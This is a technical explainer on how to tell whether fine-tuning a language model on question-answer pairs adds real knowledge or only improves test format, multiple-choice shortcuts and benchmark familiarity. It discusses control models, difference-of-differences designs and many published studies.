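The pairs probably didn't contain many of the answers, such as the yield strength of a particular steel. Format can't easily explain the whole gain either, because both models had trained on examples of each task. Reading about chemistry in the pairs may have improved how the model represents formulas and compound names, which made the tasks easier to learn. Or a plain text predictor may learn any new task faster after practice at following instructions, in which case pairs about cooking would have helped as much. Wan and colleagues' experiments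 don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" for any practice that uses knowledge of how a test works to prepare a model's training. The phrase excludes training on the test's own questions, which everyone regards as cheating. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions from old school exams to the pretraining data, or choose among datasets by checking which gives the best benchmark scores. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs nearly always counts, because the tests also consist of questions.

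To measure the effect, they fitted a simple formula to their models' scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in its pretraining, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c* is the value of log *C* below which models do no better than that. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are than older ones with equal pretraining computation. The difference was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

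Their remedy was to give every model the same large amount of practice before the comparison. It worked on GSM8K, where the practice consisted of about 600,000 mathematics problems, as well as on MMLU. Afterward, θ was small and statistically insignificant on both tests. Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones, and some that had scored at the level of guessing improved by more than ten points.

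Two further experiments make it unlikely that something else about the newer models explains their lead. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When both groups then received further practice, that lead disappeared too.

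The other experiment used ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the usual form of these tests, the program computes the probability of each possible answer as a continuation of the question and selects the highest, without showing the model a lettered list of options. The newer models had no significant lead on either test in this form. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Models that had memorised the questions should have been ahead in both forms, so practice at multiple choice is a better explanation.

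The adjustment also changed the models' ranking. On MMLU, the 56 models moved an average of 4.8 places, and one moved 16. On GSM8K, the average move was 7.7 places and the largest was 21.

For a model trained on pairs from papers, the equivalent is to give the original model and the trained one the same practice on the test's format before comparing them. Wan and colleagues' SciQ experiment did this by training both versions of LLaMA-1 on 10,000 SciQ examples, and a gain of 0.9 points remained. But further fine-tuning can make a model forget facts, including those it has just learned from the papers, so a lead that disappears after heavy practice may have reflected some real knowledge. A comparison should therefore also check that the model can still answer questions about the taught facts.

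Practice data can also be expensive or unavailable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts each model to a benchmark without a separate training set, using one sample question and reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This made model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much more consistent with each other, as one would expect if the models' differing familiarity with the tests had distorted the earlier rankings.

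### Why multiple-choice scores rise so easily

A small amount of training helps much more with multiple-choice questions than with open ones. Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, fine-tuned four sizes of T5, an early Google language model, on 32 to 2,048 examples of various tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, the score changed by less than 2 points across that range. For a fairer comparison, they also put the questions from one dataset, Natural Questions, into both formats. The scores below measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

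| Model size | With options, 32 examples | With options, 2,048 examples | Open, 32 examples | Open, 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 14.5 | 52.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 800 million | 55.2 | 70.3 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| 3 billion | 64.2 | 75.4 | 14.7 | 17.5 |

The largest model gained 11.2 points when questions came with answer options and 2.8 points when they did not. Some of the 2.8-point gain may come from memorisation, because 11.7% of the test answers also appeared as answers in the larger training sets. The smallest model's large gain with options probably comes partly from learning to reply with one of the options at all.

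Kirstain and colleagues suggest that the training teaches strategies such as elimination. To answer an open question about the capital of Micronesia, a model must have learned that it is Palikir. If the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, a model can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the other two. Elimination can be used on every question of this kind, whereas knowing one capital doesn't help with the next question. They also suppose that models can't learn new facts from training sets of this size. In later experiments with invented facts, models did learn them given enough repetition, but the contrast between the formats doesn't depend on that claim.

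#### Using the options

Models with far greater abilities still depend on the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. They define exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where *A*_MC is the accuracy with options, *A*_FT is the accuracy without them and *k* is the number of options. The formula compares a model's multiple-choice score with what it would get by answering the questions it can answer unaided and guessing at the rest. Suppose a model answers 55% of the questions without options and 90% with four. Guessing would lift the 55% to about 66%, so *E* is about 24 points.

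Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Part of this gain is legitimate, since a model that calculates 4.9 can choose 5.0 as the nearest option. But for reasoning models, choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which the options turned a wrong answer into a right one. Strict marking of the free answers also accounts for some of the gap, because the program that compared them with the correct answer could mark a number wrong just for having too many decimal places.

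Some models did better than chance when given only the options, without the question. Qwen3 32B scored an average of 13 points above guessing this way. Most models also lost 2 to 15 points when Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer in some questions with "none of the above", which suggests that they had been relying on recognising the correct answer. Adding more and harder options did not reliably prevent these shortcuts. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, reasoning models still gained more from the options alone than other models did on the original MMLU.

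When a teacher model writes multiple-choice questions, it has to invent the wrong options. In the LLZO question, "monoclinic" and "hexagonal" may be options that no paper on LLZO discusses. A student model trained on thousands of such questions could learn to recognise invented options without learning anything about LLZO. According to Raman and colleagues, the best protection is to show the model the options only after it has finished reasoning about the question.

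#### Favourite letters

Consistently guessing one letter raises a model's score only if that letter is correct more often than the others. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions on a four-option test correctly without guessing. If it guesses evenly among the options on the rest, it scores 70% on average. If it always guesses A on the rest, and A is correct for 35% of them, it scores 74%, gaining 4 points from the test's uneven distribution of correct letters.

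*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions place the correct answer unevenly. LLaMA models favoured A, and nearly all models used D too rarely. If one teacher model writes both the training items and the test items, a student model can learn the teacher's pattern in training and use it to score higher on the test. Shuffling the options after generation removes the imbalance with almost no extra work.

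A preference for particular answer letters also lowers scores. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, although the correct letters seem to have been spread almost evenly. Its developer had the system answer each question three times with the options in different positions and took a majority vote. On a separate set of questions, the vote changed two answers, both from wrong to right, and accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%. Two answers are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a model could gain nearly 5 points without learning anything.

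*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines a method that estimates a model's preference for each answer letter from a small sample of questions and then divides it out. It reports that the corrected answers lean less towards the preferred letters, but that the model still changes its answer almost as often when the options are reordered. Some of its correct answers are therefore due to luck unrelated to letter preference.

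#### Scoring the letter or the whole answer

A program can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters or to the written-out answers. For a question about LLZO, the first method compares "B" with "A", and the second compares "cubic" with "tetragonal". Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the second method usually divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens.

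The two methods can give very different scores. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that 22 models averaged 77.8% by letter and 41.5% by full text on the harder part of ARC. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a description of a scene, the averages were 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by full text. Scoring by full text suits HellaSwag because models are good at continuing text, but a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list of options.

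Neither scoring the answer letter nor scoring the full answer text measures only knowledge, and the full-text MMLU scores on which the newer models lost their lead may understate what all the models know. The format of the training data also affects the scores, because open-ended pairs directly raise the probability of the written-out answer, while multiple-choice items raise the probability of a letter. A laboratory that reports only the score matching its own training format will tend to report the larger gain, so it should report both.

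#### The same question in four formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well training on one question format carries over to others. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and trained GLM4-9B, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, on different mixtures of formats. No test question appeared in the training set in any format. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

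| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open | Correct in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in all four formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All questions in all four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not change the score on open questions. Parse failures are unlikely to explain the rise, because language models judged any answer that the program couldn't read. The model had become better at multiple-choice tests, and someone who saw only that score would have mistaken the improvement for a gain in knowledge.

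Training on a mixture of formats also raised the score on open questions, even with the same number of training examples as the multiple-choice set. Since the test covered different questions, this looks like access gain, with the model stating facts it had previously failed to produce in open answers. The effect was much weaker on BIG-Bench Hard, an outside test made up of difficult reasoning tasks. The full mixture raised open-question accuracy on that test only from 23.4% to 24.6%, and training on multiple choice alone lowered it to 22.3%. Question-answer pairs in several formats are still the safer choice for a laboratory that wants its model to answer chemists' questions as well as score well on exams.

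### Calibration to the test and calibrated confidence

Researchers more often use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is well calibrated in this sense. Calibration to the test concerns which answer the model gives, and a model can improve at one kind of calibration while getting worse at the other.

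The Brier score partly measures how well a model's confidence matches its results. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's probability for its answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is right on 70 of 100 questions and assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer has a Brier score of 0.21. If fine-tuning makes it assign 0.95 to the same answers, its accuracy stays at 70%, but its Brier score worsens to 0.27.

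Fine-tuning on thousands of pairs with firm, one-line answers trains a student model to commit to an answer. Most tests don't penalize a wrong answer more than a blank one, so the model's accuracy may rise just because it commits more often, while a chemist who relies on it receives more wrong answers with no sign of doubt. Anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning has made the model overconfident has to measure confidence separately from accuracy.

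### When fine-tuning hides what a model knows

Unlike LLaMA-1, today's models have usually learned habits as assistants, and training on short question-answer pairs can make them lose those habits and score much lower. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three assistants of 3 to 4 billion parameters on new facts. Each model trained separately on 9,600 pairs from technical documents and on 9,600 from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models had been released.

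The models learned many of the facts. Their accuracy on reworded questions, asked without the source, rose by an average of 15.2 percentage points after fine-tuning, but their other results fell sharply.

| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Typical answer before, in words | Typical answer after, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
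| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU (knowledge, scored by the likelihood of the options) | −0.4 | none written | none written |

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340. After fine-tuning, the models gave short answers to every kind of prompt. When a prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter persuading a friend to vote, one model replied with a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital.

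On BIG-Bench Hard, parse failures rose from 6% to 45%. With that increase, a model that had scored 70% would fall to 41% even if its parseable answers were as accurate as before. This drop accounts for most of the average loss on this test. A laboratory that looked only at the score might conclude that the model had lost reasoning ability.

Some of the damage goes beyond presentation, though. A model that writes 42 words on a competition problem has skipped most of the working, which makes a wrong answer more likely. The stable MMLU scores make a general loss of knowledge unlikely, but they do not prove that the models kept all their abilities, because MMLU differs from the other tests in subject as well as in scoring. The cleanest comparison would score the same questions both by likelihood and from written answers.

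Shi and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the loss. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, and the researchers save its answers. During fine-tuning, they minimise

$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

where the first term is the usual loss on the new pairs. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on the saved answers. With this method the average decline on the five tests was 2.4 points instead of 28.1, and the models learned just as many of the new facts.

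When Shi and colleagues applied the penalty to the short factual answers instead, IFEval accuracy still fell by 43 points. The model has to be trained on its old behaviour in the situations where that behaviour is appropriate. Using the model's own answers also helped. In a simpler version of the method, scores fell by an average of 3.1 points when the model's own answers were replayed, compared with 7.5 points for other authors' answers to the same instructions.

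Brevity can also raise a score, and Shi and colleagues' results include an example. They marked the biomedical answers in two ways. The lenient way required the central fact to be right, and the strict way also required certain details and no unsupported additions. These are the results for SmolLM3, one of the three models, on 512 questions:

| Training | Central fact correct | Fully correct by the strict standard |
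|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 23 |
| LoRA | 112 | 105 |
| All weights | 190 | 179 |

The original model often got the central fact right but failed the strict standard. LoRA training raised the lenient score, which requires only the central fact, by 29 questions (5.7 points) and the strict score by 82 (16.0 points). At least 53 of those 82 therefore can't come from a net increase in correct central facts. Some may reflect details the model had learned, but many are probably due to shorter answers with fewer additions, since longer answers have more room for unsupported claims.

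## Experiments that separate knowledge from format

Several comparisons that each change only one thing can separate knowledge gain from other kinds of gain, which a single before-and-after comparison can't do. In the basic experiment, researchers collect facts that the original model can't have learned, choose half at random, and train a copy of the model on question-answer pairs about that half. They train another copy, the control model, on the same number of pairs of the same form from an unrelated field. The original model and both copies then answer questions about all the facts. Researchers can also add harder questions and other ways of scoring.

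| Part of the design | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Facts published after the model's training cutoff, or invented | The model already held the facts |
| Random choice of the taught facts | The taught facts were easier than the others |
| Control model trained on another field | Any pairs of this form would have raised the score |
| Questions in new words and in another format | The model memorised the training questions |
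| Scoring by the probability of each answer | The model only learned to write answers that the program can read |
| Multi-hop questions | The model can repeat the facts but not use them |

### Choosing the facts

Published science tests are a poor source of questions, because a model may have trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which four public base models (models trained mainly to predict text) kept writing after answering a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, although its prompt contained none of them. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a graduate-level science test, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, an elementary one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced nothing from either. If fine-tuning the ERNIE model on scientific papers raised its GPQA score, the model might only have become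 better at recalling memorised answers.

Facts from after the training cutoff avoid this problem. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests a model on 1,000 such facts, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s, so the model's training text apparently ends around 1930. With an ordinary model, researchers have only a year or two of papers to choose from, and some of those papers repeat results that appeared earlier in a preprint, which is not a risk with invented facts.

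Even then, a model can guess. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports testing six models before any fine-tuning. They answered between 3.8% and 6.0% of the questions correctly, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Larger models usually know more, so the correct answers were probably guesses. A stricter check discards every fact that the model already gets right. Researchers then have to filter the untaught facts in the same way, because a model that missed a question by bad luck will sometimes answer it correctly on the next attempt without any training.

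An experiment can show a false knowledge gain if it uses facts the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Afterward, the model was 21 points more accurate on the known facts in its training set than on other known facts, because training had preserved its recall of the facts it repeated and damaged its recall of the others. Someone comparing taught with untaught facts would mistake those 21 points for new knowledge.

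Random choice matters because researchers who pick the taught facts themselves may pick the clearest ones. They also have to decide whether to randomise single facts or whole papers. If they leave out the pair about LLZO's crystal form but keep the pair about its conductivity, the sixtyfold rise in conductivity is a clue that doping changed the crystal form, so the omitted fact is still partly taught. Leaving out whole papers removes most such clues. But the facts in one paper tend to be similarly easy or hard, so a test of 1,000 facts from 100 papers gives less certainty than a test of 1,000 unrelated facts.

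Testing on untaught facts can also reveal whether a model has raised its score by learning the most common answer. If most of the taught dopants keep LLZO cubic, a model can learn to answer "cubic" for every dopant, and it will then do better on the untaught ones too. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026), a study that stores invented facts in memory modules added to a model, includes a baseline for this shortcut that always gives the most frequent taught answer for each kind of question.

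### Training the control model

The control model should start from the same original model as the one being tested and train with the same settings. Its question-answer pairs should come from the same teacher model and match in number, length and style, differing only in subject. Its test score then shows what practice with such pairs achieves without the relevant facts. For the same purpose, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model equal practice before comparing them.

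Irrelevant practice can have a very large effect. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with fictional capitals, every copy of the model learned the same facts, and only the earlier practice differed.

| Earlier practice | Correct list entries |
|---|---|
| Plain statements about other capitals | 0.0% |
| Other capitals in five wordings | 97.7% |
| Currencies, in two wordings | 90.0% |
| Wrong capitals, in one wording | 63.9% |

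Practice with currencies worked almost as well as practice with capitals, even though it can't teach a model any capitals. Ren and colleagues similarly found that a model can improve by training on its own wrong answers. The copy that had practised only on plain statements still gave no correct list entries after four times as many training steps on the capitals.

### The difference of differences

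The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory trains a model on question-answer pairs about battery materials and a control model on the same number of pairs about medieval history. Before training, the original model answers 20% of the battery questions correctly by inference or guesswork.

| Questions and model | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught facts, battery model | 20% | 55% | 35 |
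| Untaught facts from the same field, battery model | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| The same questions, control model | 20% | 28% | 8 |

The gain specific to the taught facts is the change on those facts minus the change on the untaught ones, which is why it is called a difference of differences:

$$(T_1 - T_0) - (U_1 - U_0) = (55 - 20) - (32 - 20) = 23$$

*T* is the score on taught facts and *U* is the score on untaught facts, with 0 marking scores before training and 1 marking scores after. The same subtraction splits the other 12 points. The control model gained 8 points without reading anything about batteries, so the laboratory attributes 8 of the 12 points to format and the remaining 4 to the field. The 35-point gain is therefore 23 + 4 + 8.

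These labels are imprecise. The 8 points also include any access gain or calibration to the test that training on pairs about any subject would produce. The 4 points might come from better recall of battery chemistry the model already knew, or from background facts that appear in both taught and untaught papers.

With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of the 23 points is about 4 if the four scores vary independently, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The standard error of the 4 points is about 3, so the field may have contributed nothing. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 4,200 questions. These figures leave out the randomness of training, since a second run on the same pairs in a different order would give slightly different scores.

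#### Do the parts add up?

The split assumes that format practice raises scores by the same number of points on questions about taught and untaught facts. This is doubtful, because better formatting can only help when the model has a correct answer to format.

Suppose instead that the score is the share of questions for which the model has the right answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that it states acceptably. Before training, the invented model has the answer to 40% of the questions and states half of them acceptably, so it scores 20%. Training raises the second share to 80%, which raises the score on untaught facts to 32%. To score 55% on taught facts, the model must have the answer to about 69% of them. With the improved format, those extra answers raise the score from 32% to 55%, a gain of 23 points. Without it, they would have raised the score from 20% to 34%, a gain of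 only 14 points. The other 9 points depend on both the new facts and the new format, so they can't be assigned to either alone.

Jang and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case. Learning the capitals without varied practice did not improve results on the list entries. Varied practice alone could hardly have helped either, since the capitals were invented and the model could not have learned them from practice. Subtraction would therefore credit the whole gain to whichever kind of training the researchers added second.

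Forgetting also complicates the untaught score. Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and tested it on facts not in those examples. With the same training examples, accuracy fell by 2.6 points under ordinary fine-tuning but rose by 3.1 points under self-distillation, which limits drift from the earlier model. If such questions were used to measure the untaught score, the choice of method alone would change it by 5.7 points.

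#### Memorised wording

Some of the 23-point gap may also come from memorised wording. The model has trained on the taught questions, perhaps dozens of times, and has never seen the untaught ones. If it has learned only to write "the cubic form" after one particular string of words, its answer is still marked correct. In the invented example, suppose the laboratory rewords all the questions. The score on taught facts drops from 55% to 44%, while the score on untaught facts stays at 32%, so the gap shrinks to 12 points.

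*Writability and the Pathway* uses four sets of 50 test items to check for memorised wording. Two sets cover the taught facts, one in the training wording and the other as natural questions that never appear in training. The other two do the same for untaught facts. According to the paper, an answer to a natural question may be marked wrong only because of its format, since the scoring requires an exact match and the prompt doesn't ask for a short answer. A lower score on the natural questions is therefore weak evidence of memorised wording unless the scoring accepts answers in different forms.

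Scoring by probability avoids this problem. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) presents a test in which each item has a short context and two possible continuations, one true and one false. In one item, the continuations say that the name of the English town Oldham comes from the Old Norse "Aldehulme" or from "Aldenhume". The test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two continuations, so the model doesn't write anything and there are no parse failures. For LLZO, one continuation could say that the conductivity rose sixtyfold and the other that it rose fortyfold. But the true continuation may closely follow the source, so a model that has memorised the passage can pass without being able to answer a question about it.

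Multi-hop questions are much harder to answer by memorising. If a model learns from one pair that tantalum keeps LLZO cubic, and from another paper's pair how well cubic LLZO conducts, neither pair contains the answer to a question that combines the two facts. But training can also make a model better at combining facts in general, so researchers also need multi-hop questions about facts that the training pairs don't cover, and should ask the control model the same questions.

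### A reward for format alone

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* that multi-hop scores can rise without any new knowledge. They used reinforcement learning instead of the usual training on question-answer pairs. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The models trained on questions about invented people, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and were tested on questions about real facts, with the relevant articles in the prompt. The smallest model's scores on the test questions rose by 56% to 131% of their starting values.

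To measure how much format contributed, Kabra and colleagues trained more copies of the model, rewarding them for putting an answer between the required tags whether or not it was correct. The scores below, from two tests, measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | MuSiQue, before | MuSiQue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
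| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The older Qwen model rose from almost zero to 0.43 on HotpotQA without any reward for correct answers. The Qwen3 models changed little because they already used the tags. Since the gain from learning the format can differ between models, even within a family, each experiment needs a control that starts from the same original model.

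Kabra and colleagues conclude that the Qwen3 models improved entirely because they learned to combine facts. This interpretation is reasonable for Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 0.48 on HotpotQA after training on arithmetic problems, compared with 0.38 after training with the format reward. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, each with a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the format reward may account for most of the gain.

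They also tried supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the arithmetic problems, which is closer to training on question-answer pairs. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on such problems rose from 2% to 77%, but its HotpotQA score rose only from 0.36 to 0.40, about the same score as with the format reward. Without the format-reward control, that increase might have looked like a small improvement in reasoning.

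### Varying the topic and the starting model

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses training on cooking as a control condition. Its dataset contains 351,162 sets of step-by-step instructions extracted from web pages on 14 topics, including science and food. A model receives a goal and a list of materials and has to write the steps. A language model then checks whether the steps contain a mistake that would prevent success. The main training again used reinforcement learning, with that check as part of the reward.

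They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on all topics, science alone and food alone, for 1,000 steps each. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Training topics | Science questions | Food questions | All 14 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Science only | 8.4 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Food only | 1.9 | 8.1 | 5.6 |

With the food model as the control, 6.5 points of the science model's 8.4-point gain on science questions are specific to training on science. With the science model as the control, only 0.6 points of the food model's 8.1-point gain on food questions are specific to training on food. The test had 500 questions per topic, so the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, and the 6.5-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

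The asymmetry may arise because recipes are too alike to teach general habits that also help with laboratory procedures, while science instructions are varied enough to help with recipes. If so, a narrow control field would make the format gain look too small and the knowledge gain too large. Using two or three control fields would show how much the estimates depend on the choice.

Chang and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining. They took versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B that its developers had published from different stages of pretraining, and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning followed by the same reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning added 3.4 to 5.4 points at every stage. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a model that had completed 10% of its pretraining and 20.3 points to the fully pretrained one. Chang and colleagues reason that a model early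 in pretraining can learn a format as easily as a fully pretrained one, so a gain that grows with pretraining can't come mainly from learning the format.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model with few right answers also has little to gain from presenting them better. The counts of formatting errors are more convincing. At the end of pretraining, the model wrote the wrong number of steps in only 3.4% of its outputs, and correcting those could not have added 20 points. Better formatting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. But we would also expect the gain to depend on pretraining if the later training mainly brings out what the model has already learned, so the result is not evidence of new knowledge.

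Answer length was a much bigger problem. Chang and colleagues normally rewarded answers for staying close to the reference length, and with this reward Qwen3-8B rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Without it, the model reached 67.0%, but its answers were 53% longer than the references. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but Chang and colleagues had already found that their checker gave higher scores to wordier versions of the same instructions.

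Another of their experiments separates memorised text from usable knowledge. They trained Olmo 3 further on running text in which certain web pages appeared zero to ten times, then tested it on instructions from those pages. The pages that appeared zero times served as the untaught set.

| Times each page appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the page, 7B model | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
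| Correct instructions, 7B model | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| Correct instructions, 32B model | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

Training on the pages once slightly improved the instructions that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote. After ten appearances, its perplexity on the pages (a measure of how poorly it predicts them, where 1 is perfect prediction) was close to 1. But its instructions were no better than after one appearance, so the later repetitions mostly made it memorise the wording.

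### Training on half a test

The closest published match to the design in training method is *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026). They randomly split each of three tests in half: MuSR (reasoning problems about stories), MBPP (short programming tasks) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They then trained Olmo 3 on one half, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on answers from a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5. The training questions were either exact copies or rewritten versions that require the same solution. After training, they tested the model on both halves.

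| Test and training data | Before | Half used in training | Other half | Difference between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 |
| MuSR, most heavily rewritten | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | −0.4 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 |

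On MuSR, the model gained more than 20 points, and none of the gain was specific to the questions it had trained on. It had learned something about how MuSR problems work, or how Claude reasons about them. Testing only the first half would not have shown whether the gain extended to other questions.

On MBPP, training on exact copies of half the test tasks produced a gain of 14.2 points specific to that half, while training on rewritten tasks that needed the same solutions produced a gain of 1.5 points. Most of the larger gain therefore depended on seeing the same text again, which shows how memorised wording can inflate a difference of differences. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training had already included about half of that test.

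Training on texts about similar topics did not by itself produce the gains. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on the texts in Olmo's training data that were most similar to the MuSR questions but did not share their solutions, and the score stayed between 65% and 69%.

They also compared the model's progress with its scores on related tests. Training on MuSR left the model's score on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, at about 28%. Random guessing would score 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. A control test is informative only if the model starts well above chance. Training on the rewritten MBPP tasks raised the model's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that it learned something useful beyond MBPP.

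A further experiment included a proper control, a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 10,000 ordinary examples. A second copy trained on the same set, but with 500 of the examples replaced by rewritten problems from one half of MuSR. The second copy finished 13.2 points ahead of the control on that half and 9.9 points ahead on the other, so the gain specific to the trained half was 3.3 points. Measured against the original model instead, that gain was only 0.5 points, because the control had itself improved by 5.0 points on the first half and 7.8 on the other. With 125 questions in each half, either figure could be due to chance.

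Solving one mystery can teach a model how to solve another, but learning the conductivity of one ceramic tells it much less about the next. We would therefore expect more of any real gain from training on facts from papers to be specific to the taught half. These results show how much of a gain can also appear on the untaught half, but they don't show that training on papers teaches nothing.

### Facts known in one format and not in another

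All of these calculations are based on the assumption that a model either has a fact or lacks it. If that were true, a model that could answer an open question about a fact should also be able to pick the correct answer from four options, provided it could handle the multiple-choice format.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this prediction in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, using 230 well-known facts, such as capitals and company headquarters. They tested 105 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved during its training, presenting each fact in six formats, including open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice and true/false statements. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model could already retrieve a fact in one format but did not retrieve it in another when expected, despite being competent in that other format. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

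These figures are less striking because the researchers counted the model as competent in a format once it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in that format. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model was still learning the format, not because it lacked the fact.

Experiments that switch off parts of other models provide stronger evidence. For each combination of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of components that the model needed. In one set of results, switching off those components lowered accuracy on the target combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. So at least some of the components the model uses to state France's capital in an open answer are separate from those it uses to pick the capital from a list.

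Jang and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge is stored in a more unified way. When their model failed to give capitals in list entries, they replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a plain statement, and accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a statement about a different country worked almost as well. The model had therefore already learned the capitals, and one general adjustment made them available. The two findings are compatible, because Jang and colleagues varied only the wording of a request for the same output, while a true/false question requires a different operation. Their model was also small and had learned each fact in a single form.

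Elhelo and colleagues also tested a statistical version of the single store, in which the probability of a right answer is the product of one number for the fact and another for the format, so that its logarithm is a sum of two terms. They rejected this model at every stage of training. In the final version, particular combinations of fact and format explained 23% of the variation. The product used above to correct the invented example is therefore also too simple.

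A gain in open answers is better evidence of widely usable knowledge than a gain in multiple choice. Of the facts that the model first learned to pick out from options or judge as true or false, only 3% to 42% appeared on time in other formats, not counting true/false questions. Of the facts it first learned to state itself, 40% to 90% did.

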